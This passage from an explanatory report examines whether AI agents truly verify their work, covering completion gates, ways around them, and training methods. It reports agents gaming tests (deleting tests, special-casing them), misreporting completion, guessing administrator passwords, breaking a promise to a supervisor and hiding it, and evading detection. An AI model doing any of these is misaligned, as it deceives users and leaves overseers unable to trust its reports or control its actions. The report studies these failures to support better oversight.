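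PolicyGuide, a system by Kang and colleagues, uses a second language model as the verifier instead of logical rules. Before the agent answers each customer message, the verifier finds the first unfinished step in a graph of the procedure and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. If the agent tries to change an account too early, the harness removes the tool call and the verifier sends a correction.

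With PolicyGuide, GPT-5.4 solved 61% of telecom problems on all four attempts, up from 19% without it. It solved the problem and followed the whole procedure in 56.2% of runs, up from 17.5%. Airline tasks improved less, from 46% to 62% solved on all four attempts, and the small gain on retail tasks could be due to chance. An older system that checked only proposed account changes barely helped with telecom problems, where much of the procedure is telling the customer what to try. Guidance therefore probably contributed more to PolicyGuide's gains than blocking did.

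The response to a violation also matters. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of enforcing the same rules on seven models. The first blocked a wrong call and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. This raised the average compliance score, the weighted share of rules followed, from 0.76 to 0.85, and five of the seven models improved. The second ended the run after repeated violations of a rule, and the average was 0.75. By the published scores, three models did worse with the second method than with no enforcement, because an agent can't recover from a mistake once its run is over.

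Warnings improved compliance but raised the share of correct answers by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. The rules also came from a known correct sequence of calls for each task, so a warning could hint at the solution. A real company would have to write its rules without knowing that sequence.

Some rules can't be enforced call by call. AgentLTL gives the example of a rule that the agent must eventually cite every search it makes. An agent that hasn't cited a search might still do so before the run ends. Only a completion gate can enforce such a rule, and AgentLTL has none, so it scores these rules after the run.

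Agents can also bypass PolicyGuide and the warnings in AgentLTL. PolicyGuide intercepts only one call between customer messages, so the same change goes through if the agent immediately tries it again. Kang and colleagues therefore describe their gate as advisory.

### What gets past a gate

A gate can confirm that a check ran and passed, but not that the check could have failed. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in the web framework Django, where the "flush" command had no effect. Programs often hold output back to send in batches, and this command is supposed to send it immediately. Qwen3-Coder-30B made the program flush after every write but didn't fix the command itself.

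The project's test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether any flush had happened. The writes had caused a flush, so the test passed. The agent had run the right test on the final version of its code, so even a strict gate would have let it finish. The change also caused a new error with output streams that can't flush.

Requiring the agent to run the most relevant tests would help somewhat. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang and colleagues looked at the first passing test in 893 runs. When the agent had used the test file or module that the hidden tests belong to, its code passed the hidden tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% when it had used other tests from the project. Requiring the right file would therefore still have let through wrong code in 28% of the runs that used it.

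The tests in a file may also cover the requirements unevenly. In a task from *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had to write the part of a web browser that arranges a page. Its code passed every test visible to the model but gave the wrong size to "floats", which are elements that text wraps around. Only two of the visible tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

Some gates can accept almost anything. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 such gates in their own published catalogue of 69 agent workflows, and all 47 had passed review. If a gate requires that no test fail, for instance, an agent can pass it by deleting the tests. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It recognized citations using its own list of known cases, so it never examined an invented case from a law report that wasn't on the list.

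After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. But the researchers had used the same examples to guide the repairs. When they damaged the work in new ways, the gates accepted 23.3% of it.

A gate that only checks for a passing test also won't detect whether the agent changed the program afterwards, as happened in some of the finite-element runs. The harness can catch this by recording which version of the program each result belongs to. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a design software company that does this for test results and human approvals. In one case, new code arrived after approval, so the system cancelled the approval and did not reuse the old test results. This is one company's report on five proposed changes, with no comparison group, so it shows that the method is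 workable but not how many errors it prevents.

Blocking completion until a check has run doesn't help if the block can be passed without the check. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped". In Claude Code, a hook that crashes lets the action go ahead on most events unless the user has set the hook to block, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Anyone who relies on such a block should test what happens when the check itself breaks.

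The agent can also see the evidence and finish anyway. In one of the five silent failures that got past the gate on mechanical parts, DeepSeek V3.2 designed a bushing, a sleeve with a hole that should have been 30 mm long. The measurements showed the hole stopped at 15 mm. The agent noted in its final message that the hole was only half the required length, but still declared the part done.

### What if the check can't run?

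A gate that accepts only a passing test leaves the agent stuck when the tests won't run. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents behave when they are stuck, though without a completion gate. The study took bug-fixing tasks that agents could solve and broke the environment, for example by making the source code read-only. When only outside help could fix the problem, agents saw enough evidence to realise this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% of runs they kept trying until they ran out of their 80 steps. Some guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

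Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs that included an unsafe request after the evidence was clear fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool made almost no difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it, and a few agents gave up on tasks they could have finished.

Even without the tool, these agents could end a run by marking their work as unverified. A gate that requires a passing test removes that option, which could lead more agents to fake a result or weaken the test. Letting the agent finish by reporting that the check couldn't run is safer, as long as the harness passes the work on as unverified. A person would still need to read such reports critically. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents nearly always named the obstacle when they asked for help, but 35.7% of their requests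 only partly explained what they had done and verified.

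## Can training make agents check better, or only look as if they do?

Unlike gates and instructions, training changes the model. It could teach the model to check its work better, or only to produce work that looks checked.

The result depends largely on what is rewarded. Models have improved when trained against ground truth, but the published results don't show whether agents' own checks catch more errors afterwards. When the reward depends on tests the agent can see or on the agent's own report, training can favour work that only looks successful.

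### What does the reward depend on?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of tests, another language model or a person. One common method, GRPO, compares each score with the average for several attempts at the same task, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

In an invented example, an agent tries a task four times and succeeds twice. After one failure it claims success, and after the other it admits the work is wrong. An attempt that satisfies the grader scores 1 and any other scores 0, except that the last column gives 0.4 for an honest admission. The table shows each score minus the average.

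| Attempt | Grader reads only the report | Grader runs hidden tests | Hidden tests, with credit for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, claims success (two attempts) | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Wrong, claims success | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, admits failure | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

If the grader reads only the report, training rewards false claims of success as much as real successes and discourages the agent from admitting failure. Hidden tests remove the reward for wrong work, but the agent still gains nothing by admitting a failure. Giving some credit for honest admissions fixes that and gives the agent a reason to check its work, since it has to find a failure before it can admit one. But too much credit could teach the agent to give up on hard tasks.

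Smyth and colleagues suggest that rewards for apparent completion may explain the overclaims they found, though they didn't test this. They also describe how the problem could arise even with a grader that catches false claims. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, there are no false claims to penalise, and the model may learn to claim completion whether or not it did the work. The false claims would then appear only on longer or more tedious jobs.

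According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure, much as in the table's last column. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. The new training may have helped, but it evidently didn't solve the problem for long reading jobs.

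### Tests that no honest program can pass

Passing an ordinary test doesn't by itself show whether an agent solved the problem or exploited the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by altering the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. One version changed a single expected value, such as from 2 to 3. Another kept the original test and added one that required a different result for the same input.

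The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A pass therefore meant that the agent had exploited the tests, either by changing them or by making the program handle them as special cases.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short programming problems with one changed value. An agent that passed such tasks could truthfully report that all its tests had passed, but that would not be evidence that its work was right.

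Following a test instead of the description can be honest, because real descriptions can be out of date. That might justify it in some of the tasks with a single changed value, but not in tasks with contradictory tests, which no straightforward program can satisfy.

How often agents exploited the tests depended heavily on how the task was set up. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate of exploitation from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. Letting agents flag a faulty task for a person worked better on SWE-bench, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated exploitation, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

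*ImpossibleBench* measures a tendency in finished models from 2025 and can't show that training caused it. Showing that requires comparing the same model at different points in its training.

### Do models learn to follow the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares early and late versions of o3 from a single training run. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

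A model that follows its developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They used training because the model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised that it was being tested.

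Each copy then had a programming task that it could complete only by using a certain file-editing tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and it also grew in a second task, where the agent could falsify a regulatory report. In one transcript the researchers picked as an example, the model from late in training reasoned that a grader running unit tests would fail an honest refusal. It made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

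In further experiments with harmless choices of programming style, the grader's influence grew during training on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the growth was uncertain on some of them. The balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. These results count against the explanation that the late model had simply absorbed the documents better.

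A different model also became more sensitive to the grader after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its choices of programming style shifted by an average of 86 points towards what it predicted the grader would favour, compared with 33 points for the original model.

Finished models also get safety training, so these rates don't show how often they would break a promise. The experiment didn't measure false reports of checking either. But it does suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks will earn a reward. The late model broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An accurate grader might therefore get very honest behaviour from such a model, but that honesty might not last if the model believed that nobody was grading it.

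### What evaluators and users have seen

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR also tried to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable, but the gap shows how much a grader that missed the cheating could overrate the model. In training, such a grader would also reward the cheating.

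METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI had shared. METR did not test whether training caused this, and said the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes in more detail how agents avoid useful checks, drawing mainly on long, unsupervised runs with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents tended to write narrow tests that they could expect to pass, and did a poor job of testing whether the whole program worked, even when Greenblatt asked them to.

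In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to redesign a program to allow interruptions. The agent added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent described the old functions as a way to keep the program compatible with other code, which obscured how little of the job it had done.

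Greenblatt also tried a completion gate that required the agent to state that it had gone through a full checklist. The agent sometimes said this falsely, a predictable weakness of a gate that relies on the agent's word. But when Greenblatt asked it directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't.

Greenblatt guesses that failing tests earned low rewards in training, so the models learned to avoid tests that might fail. But Greenblatt also thinks the models may have poor judgement about testing, and the observations fit either explanation. The observations come from one person's use of two models on unusually hard tasks, so they can't show how common the behaviour is.

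### Learning from a teacher's repairs

Researchers have also tried training models directly to check their work better. Two earlier methods, SCoRe and S2R, used reinforcement learning to train models to verify and revise their answers over several turns. In the study where agents' first checks exposed about 61% of wrong solutions, Luo and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate a stronger one, using a method called student-conditioned verification distillation.

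1. The weaker model, called the student, works on a command-line task until it has a complete solution, which may be right or wrong.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, takes over with the same history and files. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any fault and check again.
3. The benchmark's official grader tests the final result, and the researchers discard the run if it fails.
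4. They remove the temporary instruction from the record, so that the student learns to check without it.
5. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's actions. The student's own work remains in the record as context, but it doesn't learn to repeat that part.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −Σ log P(teacher's action | task and everything before it)

with the sum covering only actions after the teacher took over. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to act as the teacher did in the same situation.

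The alternative, training the student to copy the teacher's whole runs, teaches it to check the teacher's solutions, which may contain different mistakes from its own. Luo and colleagues compared the two methods using GLM-5.2 as the teacher and the same roughly 7,500 training tasks. The table shows success rates on TerminalBench 2.1 and, in brackets, on SWE-bench Verified, which tests a different kind of work from the training tasks.

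| Student | Before training | Copying whole runs | Learning only from the teacher's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% (62.0%) | 27.7% (36.1%) | 36.3% (59.8%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% (70.5%) | 55.1% (64.1%) | 63.3% (72.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% (65.7%) | 45.3% (53.5%) | 49.8% (70.0%) |

On TerminalBench, the new method raised success rates by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points over the original models and beat copying whole runs by 4.49 to 8.61 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it avoided most of the damage that copying whole runs did.

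It is less clear whether the students became better at finding errors. On average, 5.5 points of the gain came from better first solutions, even though the students never practised the teacher's way of producing them. Another 7.2 points came from what they did after the first solution. By subtraction, better first solutions also account for about four of the seven points by which the method beat copying whole runs.

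The gain after the first solution could come from detecting more errors or from repairing them better. By a rough calculation from the averages, the three students corrected about a quarter of their wrong first solutions before training and over a third after it. Before training, they repaired only about 27% of the errors their first checks exposed. At that rate, they would have corrected only about 27% of their wrong solutions even if the checks had exposed every error, so repair probably improved. Better repair alone could explain the whole increase, and Luo and colleagues don't report the trained students' detection rates.

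The method could also teach some checks that only look useful. The official grader keeps wrong work out of the training data, but it doesn't grade the checks. If the student's solution was already right, a teacher that only confirmed that a file existed would pass as easily as one that tested the solution thoroughly. Discarding failed runs also removes any example of the teacher reporting that it couldn't fix the work, so the student isn't trained to report failure.

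### Rewarding correct judgements

A more direct approach is to reward a model for judging correctly whether its answers are right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this with small models and mathematics problems. A model answered each problem eight times, and a program compared the answers with the known solution. The model then saw a problem and one of its answers, and earned a reward if its verdict matched the program's. Half of the answers it judged were right, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

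The researchers compared this with ordinary training, which rewarded the model only for solving problems. They then asked each model to judge solutions written by another model. The table shows the share of each model's verdicts that were correct.

| Model | Before training | Trained only to solve | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
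| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge improved all three models' verdicts, but its advantage over training to solve shrank from 16 points for the smallest model to less than one for the largest. These results alone give little reason to expect a large advantage in today's much bigger models.

Learning to judge also helped the models solve problems. Across six sets of mathematics problems, models trained only to judge did about as well as those trained only to solve. The largest model scored 38.4% when trained to judge, compared with 38.9% when trained to solve, and wrote about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised its score to 40.3%. This may help explain why Luo and colleagues' students wrote better first solutions after learning to check and repair, though their training method was quite different.

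These models judged written solutions without running anything, so the results apply more to rereading than to testing. The share of correct verdicts also doesn't measure the share of errors the models caught, because a judge that approves every solution will usually be right if most solutions are correct, even though it catches no errors.

### How could anyone tell that checking had improved?

The evidence for harmful incentives is compatible with the evidence for useful training. Luo and colleagues used an official grader to select their training runs, and Chen and colleagues rewarded verdicts that matched known answers, so a model could not succeed in training just by saying that it had checked its work. Such safeguards are easier to set up for a mathematics problem than for a research report, where the grader may have little to judge except a convincing account.

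Researchers should have the agent check the same wrong solutions before and after training, mixed with right ones to measure false alarms. If each version checked only its own work, the detection rate could fall just because the trained agent's remaining mistakes are subtler, as may be true of the stronger models in Luo and colleagues' study. Researchers should also compare the agent's reports with its trajectories, because it could learn to find more errors without learning to admit the ones it can't fix.

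Developers could also penalise cheating during training, but only when they detect it. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models reading the agents' work detected 86–89% of the cheating on short problems and 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Any cheating that such a grader missed would still earn a reward, so the agent could learn to cheat in ways that escape detection. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. METR could become more concerned if a later model appears to misbehave much less, because that model may have learned to evade detection.
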